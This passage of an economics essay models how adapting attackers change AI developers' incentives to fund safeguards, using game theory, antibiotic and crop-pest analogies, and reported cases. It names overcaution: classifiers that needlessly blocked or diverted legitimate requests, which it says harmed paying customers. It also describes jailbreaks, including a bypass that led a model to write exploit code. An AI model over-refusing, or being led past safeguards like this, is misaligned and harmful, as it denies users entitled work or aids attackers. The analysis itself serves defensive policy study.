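Unlike erosion, stronger attacks can make defending more valuable to a developer, even though they leave it worse off overall. Suppose attackers become four times as strong (*h* = 4) but the defence keeps all its effectiveness. Without a defence, the expected loss is now 80. The developer's best response is to spend 15, which reduces the expected loss to 20. Its gain from defending is therefore 45, up from 32. If attackers also erode the defence to a quarter of its effectiveness, the developer spends 20 and gains only 20. The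 effect of "adaptation" on the return is therefore ambiguous unless one separates increases in attack strength that would have happened anyway from the effort attackers direct at the defence itself.

### When a firm spends nothing

The cut-off in the example resembles a result in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, where a firm jointly chooses how much to spend on defence and how widely to deploy AI. Let λ be the severity of a breach, which depends on how well the firm can contain the damage, and let θ be the capability of the AI system. The paper assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access, so the damage from a breach grows with λθ.

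The first unit of defence prevents a loss of λθ and costs 1. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on AI-specific defences, although it keeps its ordinary security. If λθ is greater than 1, it spends √(λθ) − 1 per unit of deployment.

This model has no adaptive attacker, but if one left only a share *e* of the defence's effectiveness, the first unit of spending would prevent *e*λθ in losses. The firm would then spend nothing unless λθ were above 1/*e*. A firm with a λθ of 4 would spend nothing on a defence that kept less than a quarter of its effectiveness. In this setting, adaptation could leave many firms with low stakes undefended while firms with more to lose kept spending on defence.

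Firms can also protect themselves by using less AI. In an illustration where the severity of a breach, λ, is scaled to the average cost of data breaches in each industry, a healthcare firm (λ = 2.00) deploys 1.00 units of AI and spends 1.00 on defence, while a financial firm (λ = 1.25) deploys 1.84 units and spends 1.07. Without any security risk, both would deploy 4.00 units. The healthcare firm spends slightly less in total, despite facing more severe breaches, because it has less AI to protect. A firm with a small defence budget may therefore be a cautious one, and some of what it loses to adaptation may be the products and uses it gives up.

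### Persuading attackers to stop

In Bono's model, each side takes the other's investment as given. In a Stackelberg game, by contrast, the developer commits to its defences first and can take account of how attackers will react. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who reacts to the defender's investment to Gordon and Loeb's model. They found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than is optimal in Gordon and Loeb's one-sided model, and that the best budget can jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes only slightly. A jump makes sense if a little more spending would persuade the attacker to give up.

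*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems. In its model, the developer and an attacker race to find a weakness. The developer pays for automated tests and human testers who attack the system to find weaknesses, and for repair after a successful attack. If the developer finds the weakness first, it makes a fix and no harm follows. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the developer repairs the damage.

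Let *m* be the rate at which the developer discovers weaknesses and μ the rate at which it repairs them. The attacker sees both before deciding how hard to search. Let *b* be the attacker's benefit for each unit of time that an exploit works, *r* the speed at which its effort finds weaknesses, and *c* the cost of that effort. The attacker gives up when

*m*μ ≥ *br*/*c*

Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters attackers as much as doubling the speed of discovery does. If the product *m*μ is below the threshold, the probability of a successful attack is 1 − √(*m*μ*c*/*br*). As in Bono's model, extra defence can sometimes make the attacker try harder. With repair held constant, the attacker searches harder as *m* rises, until *m* reaches a quarter of the level needed for deterrence, and then searches less. But the probability of a successful attack falls as *m* rises, even while the attacker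 is searching harder.

A developer will pay to deter attacks only if the cost is low enough. In Majumdar and Chavan's main illustration, the developer does so if an extra unit of discovery costs no more than 1 or an extra unit of repair costs no more than 0.25. If discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6, the developer adds nothing to its existing defences. Between these levels, it buys some protection and accepts that attacks will continue. For example, when discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, its spending lowers the probability of a successful attack from a half to a third.

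The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens as attacks become cheaper. Discovery costs 0.6 per unit, repair costs 1.2, and the developer loses 8 for each unit of time that an exploit works. All amounts are in the model's arbitrary units.

| Cost of attack effort | Expected loss without extra spending | Best extra spending | Remaining expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
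| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.125 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Spending again rises and then falls, this time because deterrence eventually costs too much. At an attack cost of 0.125, the developer stops trying to win the race and puts all its extra money into repair. Majumdar and Chavan calculate that the expected duration of a compromise is then 0.30 units of time, compared with 0.79 for a developer that can invest only in discovery.

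Yet the gain from defending hardly changes as the cost of attack falls from 1 to 0.125, whereas in the previous example it fell to zero. Cheaper attacks increase the harm that a defence can prevent. The model includes the attacker's decision to try harder but leaves out erosion, so nothing the attacker does makes testing or repair less effective.

Two of its assumptions make deterrence look easier than it may be for AI developers. The first is that attackers observe how fast the developer finds and repairs weaknesses. An outsider can sometimes see how quickly a known jailbreak stops working, but not how many unknown ones the developer has already fixed. The second is that each attacker pays for its own search. If a published jailbreak cuts the cost of finding one to a hundredth, *m*μ must be a hundred times as high to deter the same attacker.

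### Waiting and then patching

Money spent in advance is wasted if attackers come by another route. Böhme and Moore's "iterated weakest link" model describes a defender who faces several possible attacks and does not know which is cheapest to carry out. The attackers know, and in each round they use the cheapest one still open. The defender learns from the attack, closes that route and waits for the next. Similarly, after British banks added chips to payment cards to protect purchases in shops, criminals moved to foreign cash machines and online payments. Many banks then began issuing readers that checked PINs for online payments too.

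In a hypothetical example, a developer's system has ten possible weaknesses, each of which costs $1 million to close. Only three are cheap enough for attackers to exploit, but the developer does not know which three. Closing all ten in advance costs $10 million. If each successful attack costs the developer $2 million before it can patch the weakness, waiting costs $9 million for three attacks and three patches. Waiting is cheaper, even though it guarantees three successful attacks. If each attack cost $5 million, waiting would cost $18 million, and the developer should close all ten at the start. The two policies cost the same when an attack costs about $2.3 million.

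A developer that could identify the three weaknesses would spend only $3 million. Testing that identified them before release would therefore be worth up to $6 million to a developer that would otherwise have waited. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to include secure engineering before a product's release. In the extended model, this engineering reduces the defender's uncertainty about the product's weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs, and the defender also chooses how much to spend after release.

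Bono doubts that developers can remove the adversarial discount just by attacking their own systems. He argues that attackers can act on a weakness at once, whereas a defender must turn each discovery into a change that does not break anything else. Still, in the iterated weakest link model, testing is valuable even if it makes no single defence last longer, because the developer learns where to spend.

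Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that is rationally waiting from a negligent one, because both have known gaps and both act after an attack. Only the rational developer has weighed the drawbacks of waiting against those of acting early, and even that comparison leaves out any losses that fall on other people.

Waiting also makes sense only if the patches work and the developer eventually runs out of weaknesses to patch. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this happens under certain conditions. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and each round of testing finds any given attack that still works with probability at least ε. If the developer patches whatever it finds and no later update undoes a patch, the probability that any attack still works after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. This bound falls towards zero as *t* grows, so the developer eventually finishes patching.

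How long a developer takes to block every attack depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and the developer tests one at random each round. If each repair blocks only the attack just found, the developer needs about 7,485 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, the developer needs about 29 rounds. A repair that blocks one wording of a jailbreak is therefore worth far less than one that removes the underlying weakness, even if both stop the attack that prompted them.

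When new products and longer conversations keep adding possible attacks, the developer may never finish blocking them. Majumdar and Chavan show that it can then eventually block each attack and still have at least one open at any given moment. Adaptive attackers look for those openings. The UK AI Security Institute's repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 look more like this case than one where the possible attacks are running out. Later updates can also weaken earlier fixes, which would make waiting even more harmful.

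### Which assumptions decide the answer for AI

Whether adaptation raises or lowers what a developer gains from defending depends first on whether attackers mainly learn to get around particular defences or become stronger in general. If attackers learn to word an injection so that a filter fails to detect it, the filter becomes less useful. A better attacking model may have both effects, since it also improves attacks on systems without a filter. Tests that report only the success rate against a defended system cannot separate the two effects. Separating them also requires measuring how much the same attackers improved against an undefended system.

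If erosion dominates, its effect on investment depends on how far it goes compared with what the developer has to lose. Experiments with adaptive attackers suggest different amounts of erosion. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked seem to have kept little of their effectiveness. The safeguards that the UK institute took seven hours to defeat must have kept much of theirs against anyone with less skill or patience. In the worked example, a developer might abandon the defence in the first situation and would probably spend more on it in the second.

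Neither result can be inserted directly into the formulas, because *e* measures what a unit of spending achieves against the people who actually attack a product. No one has estimated any of these models on data from AI developers. Gordon and Loeb's 2002 article is purely theoretical. Bono illustrates his results with simulations, and Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as "illustrative rather than calibrated". *The Security Cost of Intelligence* takes its differences between industries from IBM's figures for ordinary data breaches, and does not estimate how those industries use or protect AI. Measuring how adaptation affects the private return would require data on what a developer spent on a safeguard, what misuse cost that developer, and how both changed as attackers learned. The models also concern a developer deciding how much protection to buy now. Unlike models of antibiotics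 and pest-resistant crops, they do not follow the value of a new defence over its lifetime, so they do not show whether anyone would pay to invent the next one.

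## What do antibiotics and crop pests show about innovation against evolving targets?

Drug companies and crop breeders have long had to decide whether to pay for inventions that their targets will eventually defeat. Bacteria become resistant to drugs, and pests overcome crops bred to resist them. Economic models of these industries show that adaptation can cause underinvestment in the next invention, mainly when replacements are expensive and much of the benefit goes to people other than the inventor.

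### Adaptive destruction

When a pest or microbe evolves until an innovation stops working, the innovation's owner loses the income from it. Goeschl and Swanson (2003), in *Pests, Plagues, and Patents*, call this adaptive destruction. The name echoes creative destruction, in which a competitor's better product makes an older one obsolete. They report that widely planted modern crop varieties have a commercial life of about five to seven years. How long a product keeps working can depend as much on the product as on the pest. In data they reproduce, a parasite of chickens took about a year to become resistant to the drug buquinolate, but 27 years to become resistant to nicarbazin.

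A short life has two effects on spending. Suppose a defence is worth $1 million a month while it works, and its owner discounts future money at 1 per cent a month. If attackers are equally likely to break it in any month and it lasts *N* months on average, its present value in millions of dollars is

1 / (0.01 + 1/*N*)

The next table compares a defence that lasts 36 months on average with one that lasts three, assuming the owner can replace a broken defence immediately. The net gain is the present value of defending indefinitely, minus the cost of the original defence and all its replacements.

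| Average life | Value of one defence | Average spending if each costs $2m | Net gain if each costs $2m | Worth renewing at $4m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | $26.5m | $56,000 a month | $92.4m | Yes |
| 3 months | $2.9m | $667,000 a month | $31.3m | No |

If each replacement costs $2 million, both defences are worth renewing. The owner of the short-lived defence spends 12 times as much on average as the owner of the other and gains about a third as much. At $4 million, the owner of the short-lived defence spends nothing, because each replacement would cost more than it was worth. Faster adaptation therefore raises spending until replacements are no longer worth their cost, at which point spending stops.

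The example also shows how adaptation can create underinvestment. Suppose the defence is still worth $1 million a month to society, but the developer receives only $200,000 of that. If each replacement costs $2 million, the developer will renew a defence only if it lasts more than about 11 months, whereas society would want it renewed if it lasted more than about two. The developer renews a defence that lasts three years, so there is no shortfall. If attackers learn to break it in six months, the developer stops, although society would still gain from each replacement. If they learn to break it in one month, replacing it is not worthwhile for society either. In the earlier example with $1 million steps, the shortfall was two steps with or without adaptation. Here, adaptation causes the shortfall, but only when attackers take between about two and 11 months to break each defence.

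### Why patents may pay for too little research

Goeschl and Swanson ask whether patents give companies enough reason to keep replacing innovations that pests overcome. In their model, society divides its land between farming and reserves, which supply the biological material for research. Larger reserves lead to more frequent innovations. Each innovation multiplies farm productivity by a fixed factor, and each adaptation by pests reverses one such gain. Pests adapt faster when farmers use more land.

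A patent earns its owner a profit of π a year until either a rival produces something better or pests adapt. If *r* is the discount rate, *k* the rate at which rivals overtake the product and *a* the rate at which pests do, the patent is worth

π / (*r* + *k* + *a*)

Suppose a patented product earns a profit of $1 million a year, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and a rival overtakes the product once in ten years on average. The patent is worth $6.7 million if pests never adapt, $5 million if they also defeat the product once in 20 years on average, and $2.9 million if they defeat it once in five years.

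Society loses less than the patent holder when a rival improves on a crop variety or when pests adapt to it. The rival's improvement ends the patent holder's income but gives farmers a better crop. Pest adaptation cancels one step of progress, but productivity is still one step higher than it would have been without the innovation. Companies ignore these lasting benefits, so they do too little research.

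Goeschl and Swanson also prove that faster adaptation increases the research society should do but reduces the research companies choose to do. Their *On Biology and Technology* (2003) describes the result as systematic underinvestment that worsens as resistance becomes more severe. If the proof carried over to AI, developers would cut back on new defences as attackers got faster at breaking them.

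The half of the proof that concerns society depends on a special feature of farming. In the model, reserves supply research material, but they also slow resistance, because nobody farms them. The faster pests adapt, the more valuable that second effect becomes. Without it, the conclusion reverses. The model's measure of welfare is

*Y* / [*r* − (*g* − 1)(*i* − *a*/*g*)]

where *Y* is current output, *g* is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity, and *i* and *a* are the yearly rates of innovation and adaptation. Take a discount rate of 5 per cent and a *g* of 1.1, and suppose that researchers produce three innovations a decade. If pests adapt about once in nine years, a fourth innovation each decade adds 16.7 years' worth of current output to welfare. If they adapt once in three years, it adds only 5. When adaptation does not depend on use, faster adaptation acts like a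 higher discount rate and makes research less valuable to society as well as to companies. Whether the shortfall then grows depends on which of the two cuts back faster.

Patents can also encourage the wrong kind of research. Goeschl and Swanson's *Lost Horizons* (2002) models companies that race to patent antibiotics. In the model, society would do best with a varied set of drugs, developed together, that holds resistance steady. The patent system instead rewards companies for developing one drug after another, and each discovery reduces their incentive to find more.

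### The right to build on a rival's invention

Breeders usually develop a replacement for a failed crop variety from existing ones, so it matters whether the law lets them use their rivals' varieties. *Intellectual Property Rights and Crop-Improving R&D under Adaptive Destruction* (Yerokhin and Moschini, 2007) compares two legal regimes. Under a full patent, like those the United States grants for plants, only the owner may improve the protected variety. Under plant breeders' rights, which most developing countries use, a research exemption allows anyone to use a protected variety to breed a new one.

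In the model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a race for a new crop variety. The winner earns a steady profit until pests defeat the variety, which can happen at any time with constant probability. Then a new race begins. Both firms can enter it if there is a research exemption, but only the winner of the first race can enter under a full patent.

The table gives the research costs at which firms invest, measured in years of profit from a working variety. It assumes that the discount rate is 5 per cent and that a firm working alone needs eight years on average to find a new variety. At costs between the limits shown, each firm invests with some probability.

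| Average life of a variety | Both firms invest, research exemption | Both firms invest, full patent | Neither invests, either regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | up to 4.17 | up to 4.89 | 7.14 or more |
| 10 years | up to 2.78 | up to 3.47 | 4.76 or more |
| 5 years | up to 1.67 | up to 2.19 | 2.86 or more |

The full patent makes firms more willing to enter the first race because the prize includes every later improvement. But it leaves a single firm to find all the replacements. With a research exemption, two firms search after each failure and find a replacement in four years on average instead of eight. Yerokhin and Moschini show that this benefit is greater when research is cheap. If a variety lasts ten years, firms prefer the exemption when research costs less than 1.32 years of profit, and society is then better off too. When research is expensive, the full patent does better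 in their simulations.

The same model shows how adaptation can stop firms from investing in research that would benefit society. Buyers gain half as much as the firm earns, so society's benefit is one and a half times the profit. Suppose research costs three years of profit. If varieties last ten years, both firms will invest under a full patent. If they last five, neither will, although society would gain from research costing up to 4.29 years of profit. If they last three, research is not worth its cost even to society. The renewal example follows the same pattern, and in both cases the rate of adaptation does not depend on use.

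Yerokhin and Moschini assume that patent owners never license their varieties to rivals. Licensing would let a second firm join the search, so leaving it out biases the comparison in favour of the research exemption. They also assume that nobody can begin work on a replacement until the old variety has failed. AI developers don't have to wait, since they can test and replace a filter before anyone outside has broken it.

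### Antibiotics as a shared resource

Each use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes the drug less effective for everyone else. In *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) describe the stock of working antibiotics as a common pool, a resource that anyone can draw on and nobody has enough reason to use sparingly.

A company with a patent on an antibiotic has some reason to limit sales, since resistance reduces its future sales. That reason disappears when the patent expires and other companies start making the drug. *Can Competition Extend the Golden Age of Antibiotics?* (Eswaran and Gallini, 2017) finds that a company sells too much if its patent covers only a small part of the drug's useful life. If the patent covers nearly all of it, the company sells too little, because it keeps the price high.

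Competing drugs complicate this, because bacteria that become resistant to one drug may also resist another. Eswaran and Gallini call this cross-resistance. A second drug takes sales from the first, which preserves the first drug's effectiveness, but cross-resistance wears it down. Let θ be the effectiveness a drug loses with each unit of its own use, and φ the amount it loses with each unit of the rival's use. Let γ/β measure how closely the drugs substitute for each other, from 0 for unrelated drugs to 1 for identical ones. If society sets the use of both drugs at the best level, adding the second slows resistance to the first when

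φ/θ < γ/β

In one example calculated from their formulas, the drugs are close substitutes (γ/β = 0.8). Adding the second drug reduces resistance to the first by 20 per cent if φ/θ is 0.2, but raises it by about 5 per cent if φ/θ is 1, which means that each drug harms the other as much as itself.

Cross-resistance also reduces the reward for inventing the next drug, because the target bacteria have partly adapted to it before it goes on sale. Without cross-resistance, resistance to an old drug can help a new one by weakening its competitor. Eswaran and Gallini suggest that cross-resistance may be the main reason for the decline in antibiotic research.

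An inventor has less reason to preserve its product's effectiveness when others can use it up. *Innovation and Antibiotic Use within Antibiotic Classes* (Herrmann, Nkuiya and Dussault, 2013) models a company whose new drug belongs to the same family as one that generic manufacturers already sell. If the company sells less to preserve effectiveness, the generic manufacturers use up part of what it saves. In the main simulation, the company at first discounts the value of preserved effectiveness at about 7 per cent a year, compared with its ordinary rate of 4 per cent. The company can protect itself by developing a drug that is less closely related to the old one, but doing so costs more. The paper was not peer reviewed, and its numbers are illustrative.

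Public data suggest that the world spends too little on new antibiotics. McDonnell and colleagues report that fewer than 1.8 per cent of the 13,605 mid- and late-stage clinical trials recruiting patients in August 2023 concerned bacterial infections, which cause 15.7 per cent of deaths worldwide. That share of deaths is only a rough guide to where research would help, since many people die of infections that existing drugs could treat. Most of the 60 antibiotics in development in 2020 offered little benefit over existing drugs. Eswaran and Gallini cite estimates that investment in cancer drugs earned about three times the return of investment in antibiotics, and investment in neurological drugs seven times.

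Adaptation explains only part of this shortfall. McDonnell and colleagues also point to the difficulty of finding new compounds and of recruiting enough patients with resistant infections for trials. Many antibiotics also stay effective for a long time. Doctors still use penicillin, which dates from the 1940s, so a good drug can help patients for decades after its patent expires.

The greater problem may be that a new antibiotic is most valuable when doctors keep it in reserve for infections that resist everything else. Everyone benefits from knowing the drug is available, and McDonnell and colleagues call this benefit its insurance value. A company paid by the dose earns little from a drug that is rarely used, which is why some governments have considered other ways of paying.

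Crop breeding suggests that a short product life does not by itself drive companies away. Varieties last only five to seven years, yet Yerokhin and Moschini report that private companies do most of the biological research in agriculture. A breeder can sell a new variety widely as soon as an old one fails, so pests create demand for its next product. Private breeders may still spend less on research than society would want, but they have kept developing new varieties, unlike the several large drug companies that abandoned antibiotics.

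### When slowing resistance pays

Instead of paying for a replacement, the owner of a drug or crop can try to make the current one last longer. Day, Kennedy and colleagues, in *The economics of managing evolution* (2021), derive a simple rule for when this pays. Let *E*₀ be the extra yearly profit from a working product whose owner does nothing to slow resistance, and *L*₀ the product's effective life, adjusted for discounting. Slowing resistance changes these to *E*₁ and *L*₁. It pays if

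(*L*₁ − *L*₀)/*L*₀ > (*E*₀ − *E*₁)/*E*₁

The percentage increase in the product's life must be greater than the percentage increase in yearly profit that the owner could get by doing nothing.

Their main example is Bt maize, which scientists have modified to produce an insect-killing protein. Farmers can slow resistance by planting ordinary maize on part of their land, called a refuge, where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones. A farmer with a 20 per cent refuge earns the extra profit from Bt maize on 80 per cent of the land. Planting Bt maize on all of it would raise that extra profit by a quarter, so the refuge pays if it extends the crop's effective life by more than a quarter, for example from eight years to more than ten.

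The rule also implies that an owner will not give up current profits to keep a product effective if the owner cares little about future profits. The same is true if the owner expects to do nearly as well after resistance spreads, perhaps because a cheap replacement is on the way.

When several people share the pool, each may find that slowing resistance isn't worthwhile, although all of them would gain if everyone did it. Day and colleagues give the example of hospitals deciding whether to trace the contacts of patients with drug-resistant gonorrhoea. One hospital's effort barely affects how long the drugs keep working, so no hospital gains by tracing contacts alone. Other people's efforts can make one's own more or less worthwhile. If neighbouring farms plant refuges, more insects may survive to attack a farmer's own refuge, which makes planting one less attractive. But fewer resistant insects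 may also arrive from next door to undo the refuge's effect, which makes planting one more attractive. In that second case, farmers may settle into a situation where either everyone plants a refuge or nobody does.

A seller can solve part of this problem through its contracts. In Australia, cotton farmers pay Monsanto a licence fee in advance and get some of it back if they follow practices that slow resistance. The arrangement works because Monsanto can check what farmers do and profits when its product stays effective for longer.

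### How well the comparison fits AI

Resistance to a drug spreads with use because the bacteria that happen to survive it reproduce. People who attack AI systems learn deliberately, as did the attacking models that Jain and colleagues tested. Skilled attackers can also break a defence that has hardly been used, as the UK AI Security Institute did with models before their release. But people, unlike bacteria, can be deterred by effort and punishment. A developer can close an attacker's account or make attacks so laborious that most people give up.

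Ordinary use also weakens AI defences less than it weakens antibiotics. Even a correctly prescribed antibiotic encourages resistance, but someone asking a chatbot for a recipe gives attackers no information about its filters. Refused requests do give attackers some information, especially when users share them online. Even then, a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks, such as CaMeL, may lose little of its effectiveness.

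Goeschl and Swanson's strongest result probably does not carry over to AI, because it requires an innovation to last longer when it is used less. If a developer put a filter on fewer products, the others would be exposed, and a determined team could still study the filter wherever it remained. Yerokhin and Moschini's model, in which innovations are destroyed at a constant rate, is closer to the AI case but still imperfect, since a widely used AI system is a more valuable target and may attract more attackers. In either case, faster adaptation can make a new defence less valuable to society as well as to the developer.

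Day and colleagues' rule can still apply if a developer limits what attackers learn. If stricter checks on new accounts reduced the extra profit from a defence by 5 per cent, they would pay for themselves if the defence lasted a little over 5 per cent longer as a result. A developer that expects to replace the model in a few months would have less reason to add them.

Attacks that work on several AI systems are a fairly close parallel to cross-resistance. In the replay tests by Jain and colleagues, successful attacks worked less than a fifth as often on a different model as on the original, which gives a crude estimate of about 0.18 for φ/θ. This suggests that differences between companies' models offer some protection, as a variety of antibiotics can. But the replayed attacks targeted particular tasks, and a universal jailbreak might transfer more easily. Companies that buy the same filter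 also share its weaknesses.

The largest difference is the cost of replacement. Developing an antibiotic usually takes 10 to 15 years, and McDonnell and colleagues cite an estimate that a company needs a reward of about $3.1 billion to make it worthwhile. A developer that hosts its own model can install a new filter for all its users almost at once. Anthropic replaced the broken classifier on Fable 5 within weeks. In the renewal example, if a replacement cost $100,000, a developer that received only a fifth of the benefit would still renew a defence that lasted little more than two weeks. Adaptation is therefore less likely to discourage routine patching than other kinds of defence.

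A new type of defence costs more to invent, and its inventor may be unable to keep the benefits because rivals can copy a published method. In this respect, AI is closer to the research exemption in Yerokhin and Moschini's model than to the full patent. In that model, the exemption works well when research is cheap but can discourage firms when it is expensive. A structural defence such as CaMeL could therefore attract too little investment, even though it should last longer than a filter.

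AI developers seldom depend on patents to earn a return on their defences. They mostly use these defences to protect their own services, so they don't lose royalties when an attacker breaks one. Their return depends on how much of the harm they prevent would otherwise have fallen on them. A security company that sells filters is more like a seed breeder, because each broken filter threatens its sales but also gives customers a reason to buy the next one.

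## Which gains and losses reach the developer, and which fall on others?

Safeguards take up a developer's computing and staff time, delay its releases and annoy some of its customers. They also let it sell a model that might otherwise be too dangerous to release widely, and help it avoid some of the trouble that follows when a safeguard fails. Other people benefit when a safeguard prevents a fraud or a cyberattack, and lose out when it blocks their legitimate work, but the developer has less reason to consider those effects.

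### What a safeguard costs the developer

Anthropic has published figures on the overhead of running two generations of the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that the first generation increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised refusals on the company's public chatbot by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. Anthropic's web summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

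The second generation of classifiers uses less computing and is harder to beat. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it, which used about 50 per cent more computing than the old system. They then had a classifier that uses little computing screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

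In the table below, the second and third computing figures are calculated from ratios in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Added computing | High-risk weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 24% | 18.7 |
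| Request and answer read together | about 36% | 8.9 |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | about 7% | 8.8 |
| Same, reusing the model's own calculations | about 1% | 5 |

The last rate comes from a single weakness in 198,000 attempts, so it is uncertain. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took much effort and automated tools. Even so, these results show that engineering can offset some of what defenders lose when attackers adapt. If a developer spends $1 billion a year running a model (an invented figure), reducing the extra computing from 23.7 to 1 per cent would save it $227 million annually.

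Testing appears to cost much less. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking it. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final second-generation system. At an assumed $200 an hour, those 1,700 hours would cost $340,000, not counting pay for the researchers who built the system. The cost is the same however many people use the model, so a large developer pays less per customer than a small one.

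Wrongly refused requests can be a bigger problem than the computing needed to run classifiers if a developer sets those classifiers cautiously, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. When they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early company figures showing that Fable gave all the answers in at least 95 per cent of sessions. Up to one session in 20 therefore involved the weaker model, although some of the blocked requests may really have been dangerous.

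Later changes suggest that Fable's safeguards had blocked or diverted many requests unnecessarily. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced switches to the weaker Opus model on biology questions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60 per cent fewer requests. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The earlier caution harmed customers who paid for Fable and got answers from Opus. It would have harmed Anthropic too only if those customers complained, left or paid less.

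Delaying a release can cost even more. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day and needs two more weeks to finish its safeguards. Waiting would cost it $140 million in sales, and it might also lose some customers to a rival in the meantime.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A safeguard can also earn a developer money by letting it sell a model more widely. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos was offered only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards were therefore worth a great deal to Anthropic, even if it gained nothing from the protection they gave to other people. That benefit lasted only as long as the government let the company sell the model.

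On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order followed a report by Amazon's researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order took effect immediately and also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

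Anthropic disputed how much harm the bypass could do. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers reported, so they do not rule out that someone could have taken the technique further.

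The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then, Anthropic had its new classifier, with a block rate of over 99 per cent. Programmers had to deal with the additional false alarms the classifier causes, and the company did not say how many there were.

Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its two newest models, and its customers lost a service that some had already built into their products. Greenberg Traurig advised those customers to find any software that called the models, reroute it, and check whether the replacement met their legal and contractual duties. Other companies could keep selling models that, according to Anthropic, could do everything described in the Amazon report. If that is right, the bypass added almost no danger, and nearly all the losses came from the government's response to it. A developer's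 losses from a failed safeguard can therefore be far greater than the harm the failure allows.

Such a response gives developers a strong reason to prevent failures that outsiders are likely to notice and report, but much less reason to prevent misuse that nobody will trace to their models. It may also encourage wide safety margins, since a false alarm inconveniences a user while a reported jailbreak might get the product shut down. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they let users do beyond what existing tools allow, and it set up new channels for reporting them. If governments used such a score, the penalty for a failure might better match the harm it caused.

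Even a costly suspension may not persuade a developer to delay a release. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could avoid all risk of a 19-day suspension by delaying its release two weeks. If it considered only lost sales, it would wait only if it put the chance of suspension above 14/19, or about 74 per cent. The threshold would be lower if it also considered the loss of customers' trust, but it might still prefer a modest risk of suspension to a certain delay.

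### Adding the harm to other people

The contest example, based on Bono's formula, assumed that a breach would cost the developer 100 and have a probability of one half without any defence. Now suppose that a breach also costs other people 300, so the total loss is 400. If *e* is again the share of the defence's effectiveness that survives adaptation, and *d* is spending on defence, society's total cost is 400/(2 + *ed*) + *d*. The best spending for society is therefore

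*d* = 20/√*e* − 2/*e*, or zero if that is negative

The developer still counts only its own loss, so it spends the same as before.

| Effectiveness retained (*e*) | Developer spends | Best for society | Shortfall | Breach probability, developer's choice | Breach probability, society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 32 | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25% | 12.5% |
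| 0.04 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The shortfall widens at first as defences erode, because the remaining risk grows and the developer counts only a quarter of the loss. When *e* falls to 0.04, the developer stops spending, even though this is where the best level of spending for society is highest. Spending 50 at that point would halve the probability of a breach and save 100 in expected losses, most of them other people's. If attackers erode the defence further, the best level of spending for society falls. It reaches zero at an *e* of 0.01, where the defence is no longer worth buying and the developer is therefore not underinvesting.

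Adaptation makes underinvestment worse in this example. In the example with $1 million steps, adaptation took the same share from every step, and the shortfall stayed at two steps. Nobody has measured which example is closer to real safeguards, so the table shows that adaptation can widen the gap, but not whether it does for AI developers.

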